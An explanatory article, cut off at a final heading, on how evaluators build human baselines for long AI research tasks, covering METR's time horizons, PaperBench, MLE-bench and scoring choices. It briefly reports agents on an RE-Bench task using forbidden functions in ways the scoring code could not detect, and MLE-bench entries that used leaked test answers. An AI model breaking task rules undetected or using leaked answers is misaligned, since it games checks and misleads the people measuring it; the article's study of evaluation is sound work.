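# Estimating human performance baselines for comparing AI agents on long research tasks

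## What is a human baseline for a long research task?

A human baseline is a measured or estimated level of human performance on a task, which evaluators use as the reference for an AI system. Suppose an AI agent (a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and continue) makes a program run 25 times faster. Whether that is good depends on how much faster a competent engineer could make the same program. Baselines for exam questions are easy to collect, since a few hundred people can take the same exam in an afternoon. For research tasks that take hours or days, they usually have to come from a handful of hired specialists, called baseliners. Each complete try at one task, by a person or an agent, is called an attempt.

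METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays people to make such attempts. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) covers 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, a person picks out the shell script from four file names. In one of the long tasks, a person speeds up a Python program for backtesting trades, which means replaying a trading strategy on past market data. They have to write custom CUDA kernels, small routines that run on a graphics processor, and keep all the program's functions. The goal is a thirtyfold speed-up, and the task's length is eight hours of human working time.

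To count as long in the relevant sense, a task needs connected steps as well as a long duration. METR's reference page for its current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly requires the outcome to depend on retaining information, tracking dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions. The same paper cautions against measuring length by an agent's own steps, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. Measuring length by human working time avoids this problem but has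 many others.

### A time to a fixed score, or a score in a fixed time

An evaluator can get a human reference from the backtesting task in two ways. The first is to fix the score and measure the time. The evaluator sets a success threshold, here a thirtyfold speed-up, and the baseliner works until the program reaches it. The hours worked, say seven hours and ten minutes (an invented figure), are the completion time. Kwa and colleagues used this procedure for the software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks in the HCAST suite, which supplied 97 of their 170 tasks.

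For the agent, the evaluator records a success rate instead of a completion time. The agent makes several independent attempts at each task, about eight in the 2025 study, and an attempt succeeds if it reaches the threshold. The success rate might be three out of eight. One task is not enough to relate this rate to human completion time, but with many tasks an evaluator can fit a curve of one against the other. The agent's time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The calculation does not use the agent's own working time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

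The alternative is to fix the time and measure the score. The baseliner gets eight hours to make the backtesting program as fast as possible, and the evaluator records the speed-up at the end. The agent gets the same task and its own budget of working time, computing power and money for the attempt. The evaluator can then compare the two speed-ups directly on this one task. METR collected its human data this way for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks.

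Under a fixed threshold, a person who reaches a 28-fold speed-up after eight hours but falls short of the threshold counts as a failure, just like someone who achieved nothing. Under a fixed time limit, partial progress counts, but the evaluator doesn't learn how much longer a person would have needed to go further. Kwa and colleagues wanted to place all tasks on a time scale, so they assigned each RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and set the success threshold at the mean score of baseliners who had worked between seven and nine hours.

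The time limit can determine whether people or AI agents score higher. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked machine-learning PhDs and several AI agents to reproduce the results of published research papers from scratch, and graded their work in progress at intervals. An agent built on OpenAI's o1, now an old model, led in the early hours, while the people were presumably still reading. Its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. It was still ahead at hour three, but the people were ahead after 24 hours.

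### The target quantity

Before collecting data, researchers have to decide what the baseline should estimate. This target quantity has four parts: whose performance is measured, on which tasks, with what budget, and how the results are summarised.

The main comparison in *PaperBench* shows how much a human baseline depends on these four parts. People scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The score is the weighted share of requirements in a detailed marking scheme that a submission meets. The people were eight current or former PhD students in machine learning who had passed a technical test, and the organisers assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about. The tasks were three of the benchmark's 20 papers. The budget was 48 hours of tracked work, spread part-time over up to four weeks, with one graphics processor and free use of AI assistants. The summary was the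 best of three attempts at each paper (best-of-k, with k = 3). Only the leading attempt at each paper continued after the first week, so we don't know what the other two would have scored at 48 hours. "PhDs beat o1" is a fair report of the result, but a different choice on any of the four parts could have changed the human score substantially.

The phrase "human level" leaves the same choices unstated. It can refer to the average professional, the best of several professionals or a leading specialist, and these differ widely. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background in the project. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* goes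 further and argues that no particular time horizon corresponds to human level, because a fixed 50% success rate has no connection to how reliably people succeed at tasks of that length. This seems right. People fail long tasks too, so a comparison that holds the agent to a set success rate should also account for how often people succeed.

### What a handful of attempts can show

In an invented example, five engineers each spend eight hours on the backtesting program and reach speed-ups of 8, 12, 15, 21 and 44. An agent reaches 25.

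The five engineers are a sample of all the engineers of that kind whom the evaluator might have hired. Their mean is 20 and their median, the middle value, is 15. The mean is higher because one engineer did far better than the rest, which is common in research work. Completion times are similarly skewed by a few very long ones, so Kwa and colleagues summarise them with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. The geometric mean of two and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary mean is five.

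Whether the agent has reached human level depends on the baseline. It beats the mean, the median and four of the five engineers, but loses badly to the best one, and the sample may not include a leading specialist in GPU programming. If the evaluator had instead measured the time taken to reach a thirtyfold speed-up, only one of the five engineers would have produced a completion time within the eight-hour limit.

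Spread is how much the results differ from one another. A common measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean. Here the standard deviation is about 14. With so much spread and so few people, another five engineers could easily have produced a mean of 12 or 30. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the whole study were repeated many times. The standard textbook formula gives roughly 2 to 38 for the mean of these five. The agent's 25 is well within that range, so we cannot tell from these data whether it beats the average engineer, even ignoring how much the agent's own score would change on a second attempt. The textbook formula is also doubtful for five lopsided numbers. METR uses a different method, the bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many samples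 drawn with replacement from the data.

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias, which pushes results in one direction. Collecting more attempts under the same rules narrows the interval without removing the bias. Kwa and colleagues average the times of successful attempts only, which they acknowledge makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR also expects a bias in the other direction, because its baseliners lack the background knowledge that professionals bring to equivalent work in their own jobs. Its times therefore probably overstate how long such professionals need.

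### Why long tasks are harder than quizzes

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR employees made 249 attempts on 66 tasks lasting seconds and succeeded in 236. Baseliners made 558 attempts on the longer tasks of HCAST and RE-Bench and succeeded in 286, about half. These longer attempts account for practically all the hours, at around four and a half hours each. They were spread over roughly a hundred tasks, so each task had five or six attempts on average, close to the invented sample of five engineers.

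*Think Fast* (2026) timed people on ordinary benchmark problems. It collected 733 attempts, nearly as many as METR, from 31 participation records, using a web app and separately recorded sessions. Of these attempts, 67.5% were correct. One participant can work through dozens of such problems, which nobody does with eight-hour tasks.

The people are also expensive. METR pays its baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus performance bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). They must have a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and pass a test in their field. At those rates, base pay alone for 2,529 hours comes to between about $126,000 and $253,000. Grading can add to the cost. Starace and colleagues found that grading a single attempt to replicate a paper could take an expert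 tens of hours, so they built an automated judge.

An attempt that fails after eight hours can cost nearly as much as one that succeeds, yet it supplies no completion time. On METR's longer tasks, the success rate often fell below 50%, partly because the tasks were difficult, but also because some baseliners lacked the right expertise and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The payment scheme also gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task with better expected earnings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

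### Who relies on the comparison

AI developers need human baselines partly because of rules they have set for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. For AI self-improvement, one of the two routes to "Critical" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which can only be defined relative to humans. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, objects that nobody can measure this definition and proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. But two months is over 300 working hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the proposal would need human data that METR does not have.

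Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the company's own research tests, which include writing kernels and training language models. Anthropic later reported that its Mythos Preview model had completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model. How much this result shows depends heavily on how the 40-hour figure was obtained.

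Individuals also use these numbers to plan. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a frontier laboratory said they assume the time horizon will keep doubling about every four months. Economists build models on the same data. Tadepalli uses human completion times to estimate how quickly AI could take over AI research, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases. His main sample of task lengths is 96 METR tasks with measured human times, the longest being 18.5 hours.

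## Whose performance does the baseline represent?

The human times behind these forecasts come from people who heard that METR was hiring, passed a test, accepted a task and finished it. They are not a random sample of software engineers. A statistician can generalise from a random sample to the whole profession because every member has a known chance of selection, but baseliners are usually whoever was available and willing. A confidence interval computed from their results applies, at best, to other people the same organisation would recruit in the same way.

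The resulting bias can make an agent look more or less capable than it is. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long baseliners take, so slow baseliners lengthen the horizon and fast ones shorten it. With a fixed time limit, stronger baseliners raise the score the agent has to beat.

### Recruitment, assignment and pay

METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university in the world's top 100, and the software engineers have more experience than the others. Kwa and colleagues think this group is probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter than an average engineer's. But top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still, according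 to a note by one of the paper's main authors (METR (2026)). Nobody has measured where the contractors fall between average and top engineers.

Researchers can screen tasks as well as people. METR's researchers started with 71 tasks that take only seconds, then dropped five because more than one person had failed them. This screening partly explains the high human success rate on the remaining 66.

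How people are assigned to tasks affects the baseline as much as who is recruited. In a hypothetical example, a graphics-processor specialist needs four hours for a kernel task and twelve for a security task, and a security specialist needs the reverse. If each person gets the task that suits them, both tasks count as four hours long. If both people attempt both tasks, the geometric mean for each task is about seven hours, more than 70% longer. Good matching also creates a reference that no individual could meet, since neither specialist can do both tasks in four hours each, yet the agent has to attempt both. Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to suitable tasks and concede that they did so imperfectly. PaperBench matched participants to papers, which strengthened its human reference in the same way.

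METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Both shorten times relative to an ordinary working day, although the scheme also encouraged some people to give up. For at least one task, METR instead rewarded longer times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the contributor had to recruit a playtester personally, and that METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed that task, so the reported hours became METR's main evidence of its length. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both but was still uneasy about the arrangement, and notes that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

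Pay also affects who applies. When Kwa and colleagues compare the costs of agents and people, they price a human expert at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of an L4 engineer at Google. METR's base rate for baseliners is well below that. Bonuses could make up the difference for someone confident of earning them, but the best-paid engineers probably had little reason to sign up.

People take longer on a task when they are unfamiliar with the material. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of facts, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another). Someone who did the same work every week would skip much of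 this.

### Contractors against maintainers

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity directly, on a very small scale. They took five recent issues (requests for a repair or change) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then had outside contractors attempt the same work, along with agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all long since superseded. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's code, giving 1 for work they could merge as it stood, 0.75 if they could merge it despite quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The agents' scores below are averages over 5 to 12 attempts.

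| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 | 69 (slight variant) | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

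The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers therefore rests on four pairs of times. The contractor's work earned full marks in only two of them, and one of those was on a variant of the issue. Issue 8 has the smallest ratio, but the maintainers would not yet merge what the contractor produced in 113 minutes, so the ratio for finished work would be larger. The description of that issue is a single sentence saying that the hierarchical bootstrap does not reweight runs, but a maintainer already knows where that code is and what the weights are for.

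Agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and roughly as well as the contractors' times would. The paper doesn't put a number on this, but its data allow a rough calculation. It starts from each agent's time horizon, which for o1 was 39 minutes. The average slope of the fitted curves in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* implies that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. Applied to the four issues with both times, the curve gives these averages:

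| Agent | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from contractor times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractor times come much closer for all three agents, although the comparison covers only four issues and an average score with partial credit is not quite a success rate. The contractor times do less well on single issues. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and no agent completed it in about 30 attempts, while two of the three did well on issue 9-2.

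Agents and contractors also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one asked, "what is bootstrapping again?" The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractors could presumably learn the tools in a few weeks of working in the repository, but the study doesn't show whether the agents could overcome their trouble with context.

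The factor of 5 to 18 should not be applied to long research tasks. It comes from four issues that each took a maintainer 20 minutes or less, and the one issue that took 235 minutes has no contractor time to compare. Some evidence suggests that the gap shrinks as tasks get longer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of repairs to public software, for which annotators estimated how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four repairs from the under-15-minutes category and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33, against the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to the category. On two repairs from the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors averaged 132 minutes against an assigned 120. The annotators may be bad at estimating short repairs. But the same pattern would appear if contractors needed a fixed amount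 of time to learn the code, since an extra hour makes a five-minute job 13 times as long and an eight-hour job only an eighth longer.

The gap between contractors and maintainers can affect the measured trend in time horizons as well as their level. If contractors were slower by the same factor at every task length, switching to maintainer times would divide every time horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. At the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper, a factor of 5 to 18 would mean that models reach any given time horizon about 1.3 to 2.4 years later. If the gap shrinks as tasks get longer, the doubling time changes too. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses time estimates for engineers who know the code, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that low estimates for easy repairs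 explain part of the difference. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1, a stronger model, had 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

The paper's overall results held up whether it used only the fastest or only the slowest human time for each task. This suggests that the results don't depend much on variation among contractors, but not whether they would hold for maintainers.

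### Competition leaderboards

Competitions offer a much cheaper human reference, because the people have already done the work. Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past Kaggle competitions and ranks each agent's submission on the final leaderboard as if the agent had entered at the time. The main measure is how often an agent wins at least a bronze medal. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, the top 100 if 250 to 999 entered, and the top 10% if 1,000 or more entered.

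The best agent in 2024, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. On the leaderboard that accompanies OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* code, whose newest entry dates from 14 February 2026, the top figure is 77.8%, but the developers of the top two agents acknowledge that their systems use leaked test answers. Among agents whose developers have not disclosed such use, the best result is 61.3%, achieved by two agents built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard relies on developers to disclose this themselves, and the benchmark has several known faults. In one competition, which involves predicting whether strangers will grant requests for free pizza, a data field gives away the outcome. In three others, the top and median scores hardly differ, so a trivial improvement can move an agent from the middle of the ranking to a medal. OpenAI plans a corrected version and has left the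 current one unchanged so that existing results stay comparable.

Since the medal rules fix the share of winners, a team picked at random from the entrants would win a medal between 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the size of the competition. An agent at 61% is well above that. But a random Kaggle team may not perform like a professional, because entrants select themselves. Some presumably submit once and lose interest, which lowers the median, while dedicated, experienced competitors raise the medal threshold. Chan and colleagues give no data on who enters. They report that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 or more competitions, which shows how demanding a perfect score would be. They don't report how often those nine miss a medal when they enter.

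Working conditions mostly favour the people. They often have weeks or months for a competition, and many competitions let them submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. The agents had 24 hours and could check only whether their file was in a valid format. But agents can use techniques that didn't exist when the older competitions ran. Chan and colleagues also had to create new test sets where Kaggle had not released the originals, so agents and people were not always graded on the same data.

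*The FM Agent* (2025) generalizes from Kaggle entrants to researchers. Its agent beat the median human entry in 51.56% of MLE-bench tasks, and partly because of the agent's medals, the paper suggests that it can outperform "the majority of human machine learning researchers" in specific, complex scenarios. But a randomly chosen entrant would also beat the median about half the time. The medals are more impressive because they show the agent near the top in some competitions, but they still compare it with Kaggle entrants rather than researchers. Results also depend on which competitions are chosen. The developers of an earlier agent, AIDE, claimed that it beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues found that models available at the time of that claim beat the median in only about 10% of the MLE-bench competitions, and concluded that the MLE-bench selection was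 harder.

Other public records have the same problem, though it is less visible. To compare time horizons across fields, METR took human times from whatever source each benchmark offered. For SWE-bench Verified, the reference person is an engineer who knows the code. For AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it is an imagined contestant who ranks around 250th in the country. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it is one of METR's researchers, who timed himself. METR chose the AIME contestant to be roughly consistent with its other baselines and notes that top scorers would need less time. A modest difference in time horizon between two of these fields could therefore come from differences between the reference people rather than from the AI systems. That is much less plausible for the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found between software and visual computer use.

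### The usual worker or a standard outsider

One view is that an agent should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the job. For METR's repairs that person is the maintainer, and Kwa and colleagues give the economic reason: an agent is worth using only if running it and reviewing its solution cost less than the maintainer's own work. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution. On a repair that would take them five minutes, an agent that succeeds with probability *p* saves an average of 5*p* minutes of work but adds 3.5 minutes of review, so it must succeed more than 70% of the time to save anything, even if it runs for free. (Easy repairs are quicker to check than the average, so the real threshold is probably lower.) If the baseline were a contractor who needs 81 minutes, an agent that succeeded one time in twenty would save time.

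The same agent could thus waste time at an organisation with an experienced maintainer but save money at one that would have to hire a freelancer. Comparing the agent with the usual worker helps an organisation decide whether to hand over a particular job, but it is a poor measure of general capability because the baseline changes with the employer. Many test tasks also have no usual worker, because someone invented them for the test.

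A standard outside expert starts with the same instructions as the agent and no private knowledge of the project, so the comparison comes closer to measuring skill alone. Using such experts also lets evaluators compare this year's agents with last year's, provided that the pool of experts stays the same. METR's 2026 note treats this consistency as more important than which convention is chosen. If METR began to recruit from AI laboratories, measured task lengths would fall and every agent's time horizon would shrink with them. However, an outsider's time overstates how much of an insider's working day the agent can take over. This should matter less for very long tasks, because an outsider who works on one project for months becomes an insider. According to Kwa and colleagues, new employees start to finish their onboarding and become productive after about a month.

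Neither reference can support a claim that an agent is superhuman, like the one in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Such a claim would require a comparison with the leading specialists in each field, and METR's contractors were not meant to represent them.

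## How is research work scored and combined into one reference?

To compare the baseliners' work with the agent's, an evaluator has to score both on the same scale. Research tasks usually produce results that vary in quality by degrees, such as a faster program, a more accurate model or a paper, and the choice of scale can determine whether people or the agent score higher.

### Scoring a single task

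All seven RE-Bench tasks are scored automatically by code that measures the result and returns a number. Two, as Kwa and colleagues describe them, are scored on run time. One is to produce a faster script for finetuning a language model (training it further on new data), and the other is to produce a fast kernel. Two more are scored on loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Another adds a model's loss to the error in the participant's own forecast of that loss. Of the last two, one is scored on a chatbot's win rate against other chatbots and the other on the share of 175 programming problems solved.

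Automatic scoring treats people and agents alike and is easy to repeat, but it has several sources of error. Run times vary with the state of the machine. When the true rate is 30%, a share measured on 175 problems is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points by chance. The win rate depends on a small language model, Llama-3 8B, which picks the winner of each comparison, so a participant can gain by producing the sort of answer it tends to pick. The scoring code can also miss broken rules. One of the loss tasks forbids certain functions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and agents sometimes used them indirectly in ways the code could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judge that this made no meaningful difference to their results.

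A larger problem is that an automatic score covers only the property someone chose to measure. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 automatically scored tasks, then used AI judges to look for new methods in each model's best solution to each task. Only three of the 252 solutions counted as novel. The strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques, which works well for speeding up a program but is only part of what people mean by research.

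A rubric breaks the work into requirements that a grader marks one by one, as PaperBench does for replications of papers. It can cover the method and the analysis as well as the final number. Errors come from requirements that the writers left out or worded badly, and from the grader, which is often an AI model. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,173 yes-or-no items for 75 requests that researchers had made to AI agents during real projects. When two AI judges marked the same work on the same items, they agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts, but the same judge was stricter in 648 of the 715 disagreements. Unlike random disagreements, which would largely cancel out over many items, a consistent difference in strictness moves every score in the same direction. This biases the comparison if one judge marks people's work and another marks the agents' work, and does less harm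 if the same judge marks both.

Experts can consider anything they notice, including flaws that no rubric covers, but they disagree with each other too. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers and contractors grade the repairs to METR's code. The maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, where 100% means that two graders' scores rise and fall exactly together. The contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%, although they spent more than twice as long on each solution.

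### From a score to a success

To calculate a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues must count every attempt as a success or a failure. Many HCAST tasks are scored only 0 or 1, and METR set a target score by hand for the others. RE-Bench baseliners had a time limit instead of a target score, so the success threshold for those tasks is the mean score of the baseliners who worked for seven to nine hours.

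The share of baseliners who reach the mean can be above or below half, so an agent with a 50% success rate does not necessarily match the average baseliner. The five invented engineers from the backtesting example had speed-ups of 8, 12, 15, 21 and 44. Their mean is 20, and only two of the five reach it. An engineer picked at random would succeed 40% of the time, so an agent that succeeded half the time would be ahead of that engineer. Skew in the other direction has the opposite effect. If four engineers reached 18, 20, 22 and 23 and the fifth ended with a barely improved program at 2, the mean would be 17 and 80% of them would pass. A median threshold avoids this problem because at least half of the sample always reaches it.

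OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had an average success rate of 40% on the RE-Bench tasks, compared with 4% for Anthropic's slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether 40% is above or below the human rate depends on how many baseliners reached their own group's mean.

The threshold is also an estimate from a few people. Without the engineer whose speed-up was 44, the mean falls from 20 to 14, and an agent that reaches 18 would pass instead of fail. Kwa and colleagues also note that RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the threshold stricter than one based on unaided people.

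Since a threshold ignores partial progress, the researchers repeated their analysis with the original continuous scores. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% time horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the 110 minutes that o3 had with thresholds. They think continuous scores extract more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstate what recent models can do. An agent that earns half of the available score every time averages 0.5 even though it never matches a person.

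### Rescaling between a start and a reference

Seconds, losses and win rates cannot go into one average as they stand. The normalised score puts them on a common scale by giving 0 to the starting solution that every participant receives and 1 to a reference solution:

normalised score = (score − start) / (reference − start)

Suppose a starting model labels 60% of test images correctly, a human expert's reference solution labels 80% correctly, and the agent's solution labels 75% correctly. The agent's solution is 15 percentage points better than the starting model and the expert's is 20 points better, so the agent scores 15/20, or 0.75. (The numbers in this and the next two examples are invented.) The formula also works when a lower result is better, because both differences are then negative.

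An expert's result could easily have been a little better or worse. If the distance from start to reference is *d*, raising the reference by *e* multiplies the agent's normalised score by *d*/(*d* + *e*). With a distance of 20 points, a reference two points higher lowers the agent's score only from 0.75 to 0.68.

The same two points matter far more when the reference is close to the start. If the starting model scores 60%, the expert reaches only 62% and the agent reaches 63%, the agent gets 3/2, or 1.5, as if it had improved the model 1.5 times as much as the expert. The agent would get 0.75 if the expert had reached 64%, and 3 if the expert had reached 61%. The same work by the agent can therefore appear clearly worse than the expert's or three times as good. On a test of 1,000 images, chance alone typically shifts a result of 62% by about 1.5 points, so errors of this size are not unusual.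 An evaluator can reduce them with a bigger test set or several reference attempts, or can drop tasks on which experts barely improve on the start.

Li and colleagues score work on their 36 tasks from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting program and an expert's reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of their seven models, averages 0.739. The average compares the model's work with one written solution per task, so it doesn't measure what a typical expert would score in the 2 to 12 hours the agents had.

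Equal reductions in run time, measured in seconds, are not equally hard to achieve. Cutting a program from 100 seconds to 50 saves 50 seconds, and cutting it again to 25 saves only 25, but both steps make it twice as fast. Taking logarithms of the run times before normalising gives the two steps equal credit. If the starting program takes 100 seconds, the expert's reference program takes 10 and the agent's takes 20, the plain formula gives the agent 80/90, or 0.89. With logarithms, the agent gets log(100/20) / log(100/10), or 0.70. The lower score seems fairer, because the agent's program still takes twice as long as the expert's.

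RE-Bench scores both of its run-time tasks by the logarithm of the time, and two of its loss tasks by log(loss − 1.5). Loss cannot fall to zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the 1.5 is presumably a rough floor. On this scale, going from 2.5 to 2.0 improves the score as much as going from 2.0 to 1.75, since each step halves the remaining distance to the floor. The normalised score therefore depends on the floor chosen. If the starting loss is 3.5, the reference is 2.0 and the agent reaches 2.3, the score is 0.66 with a floor of 1.5 and 0.57 with a floor of 1.8. Without logarithms it is 0.80.

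Using logarithms also changes a success threshold based on a mean. Averaging the logarithms of the five engineers' speed-ups is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, which lowers the threshold from 20 to about 16.8. The agent with a speed-up of 18 therefore fails on the plain scale but passes on the logarithmic one. An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the results could decide whether the agent passes.

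### Averaging over many tasks

Results on a set of tasks are usually summarised by the mean score, the median score or the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the score reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent has a normalised score of 0.6 on nine tasks and 3 on the image task, whose reference was close to the starting score. Its mean is 0.84, its median is 0.6, and its pass rate is 10% if the threshold is the reference. If the expert on the image task had reached 64% instead of 61%, the mean would drop to about 0.62 and the pass rate to zero, while the median would stay the same.

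The median is stable here because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme scores lie from the middle. For the same reason, it can hide failures. This agent could score zero on four of the ten tasks and still have a median of 0.6. The mean counts every task, but one large score can make up for several poor ones. The pass rate prevents that, but it counts a near miss the same as a blank submission.

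Even two tasks are enough for the choice of average to reverse the ranking. In this invented example, people and an AI agent each try to speed up two programs:

| | Speed-up, program A | Speed-up, program B | Mean | Geometric mean | Share at least 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| AI agent | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 50% |

The agent scores higher on the ordinary mean, but people score higher on the geometric mean and the pass rate. If each program originally took an hour, the people's versions take 30 minutes in total and the agent's take 66, so someone who needs both programs would prefer the people's versions. Someone who could assign each program to whoever does it better would gain more from the agent than either average indicates, because its version of program A takes six minutes and the people's takes fifteen.

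ARE-bench shows a reversal of this kind, although between two AI models. Qwen3.8-Max satisfied every item on 37.8% of tasks, against 30.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, but GLM-5.3-Flash satisfied a higher average share of items, 86.7% against 85.5%. Neither order is certain, because each model had just three runs per task and each gap is only one to two times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The two measures differ much more clearly across all seven models, whose scores span 40 percentage points on complete tasks and only 13 on items. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, satisfied 92.7% of items but completed 66.2% of tasks, because a single missed item fails the whole task and a task has 15.6 items on average. If its misses had been spread independently over the items, it would have completed only about 31% of tasks.

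Averages also depend on how much weight each task gets. Benchmarks often contain families of similar tasks. In HCAST, for example, one family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues drew their 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families. An agent that can make one crossword can probably make the next, so nine crossword tasks provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so the family's total weight is √*n*.

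In a hypothetical suite, one family has nine tasks and another has one. An agent passes all nine tasks in the first family and fails the one in the second. Its success rate is 90% if every task counts equally and 50% if both families count equally. The square-root rule weights the families 3 to 1, which gives a success rate of 75%.

Suppose that scores on any two tasks in a family of *n* tasks have correlation ρ, that all scores have the same variance, and that different families are uncorrelated but have the same average. The most precise estimate of that average then gives each task a weight proportional to 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This weight falls from 1 when there is no correlation, so that every task counts fully, to 1/*n* when correlation is perfect, so that the whole family counts as one task. The square-root rule lies between these extremes and is exactly right when ρ = 1/(√*n* + 1),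 which is a third for a family of four and a quarter for a family of nine. There is no particular reason for real correlations to fall as families grow, so the rule is best seen as a rough compromise. Kwa and colleagues found that the growth trend in time horizons was not sensitive to the weighting.

Weights affect the average's precision and also determine which mix of work it describes. Li and colleagues' 36 tasks include 15 on system optimisation and four on writing code for graphics processors. If all tasks count equally, system optimisation makes up 42% of the total and graphics code 11%. Applying the square-root rule to the four broad categories would change these shares to 33% and 17%. A model's average would then rise or fall depending on which of the two it does better, and neither mix is meant to match how researchers divide their time.

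### Research with no automatic score

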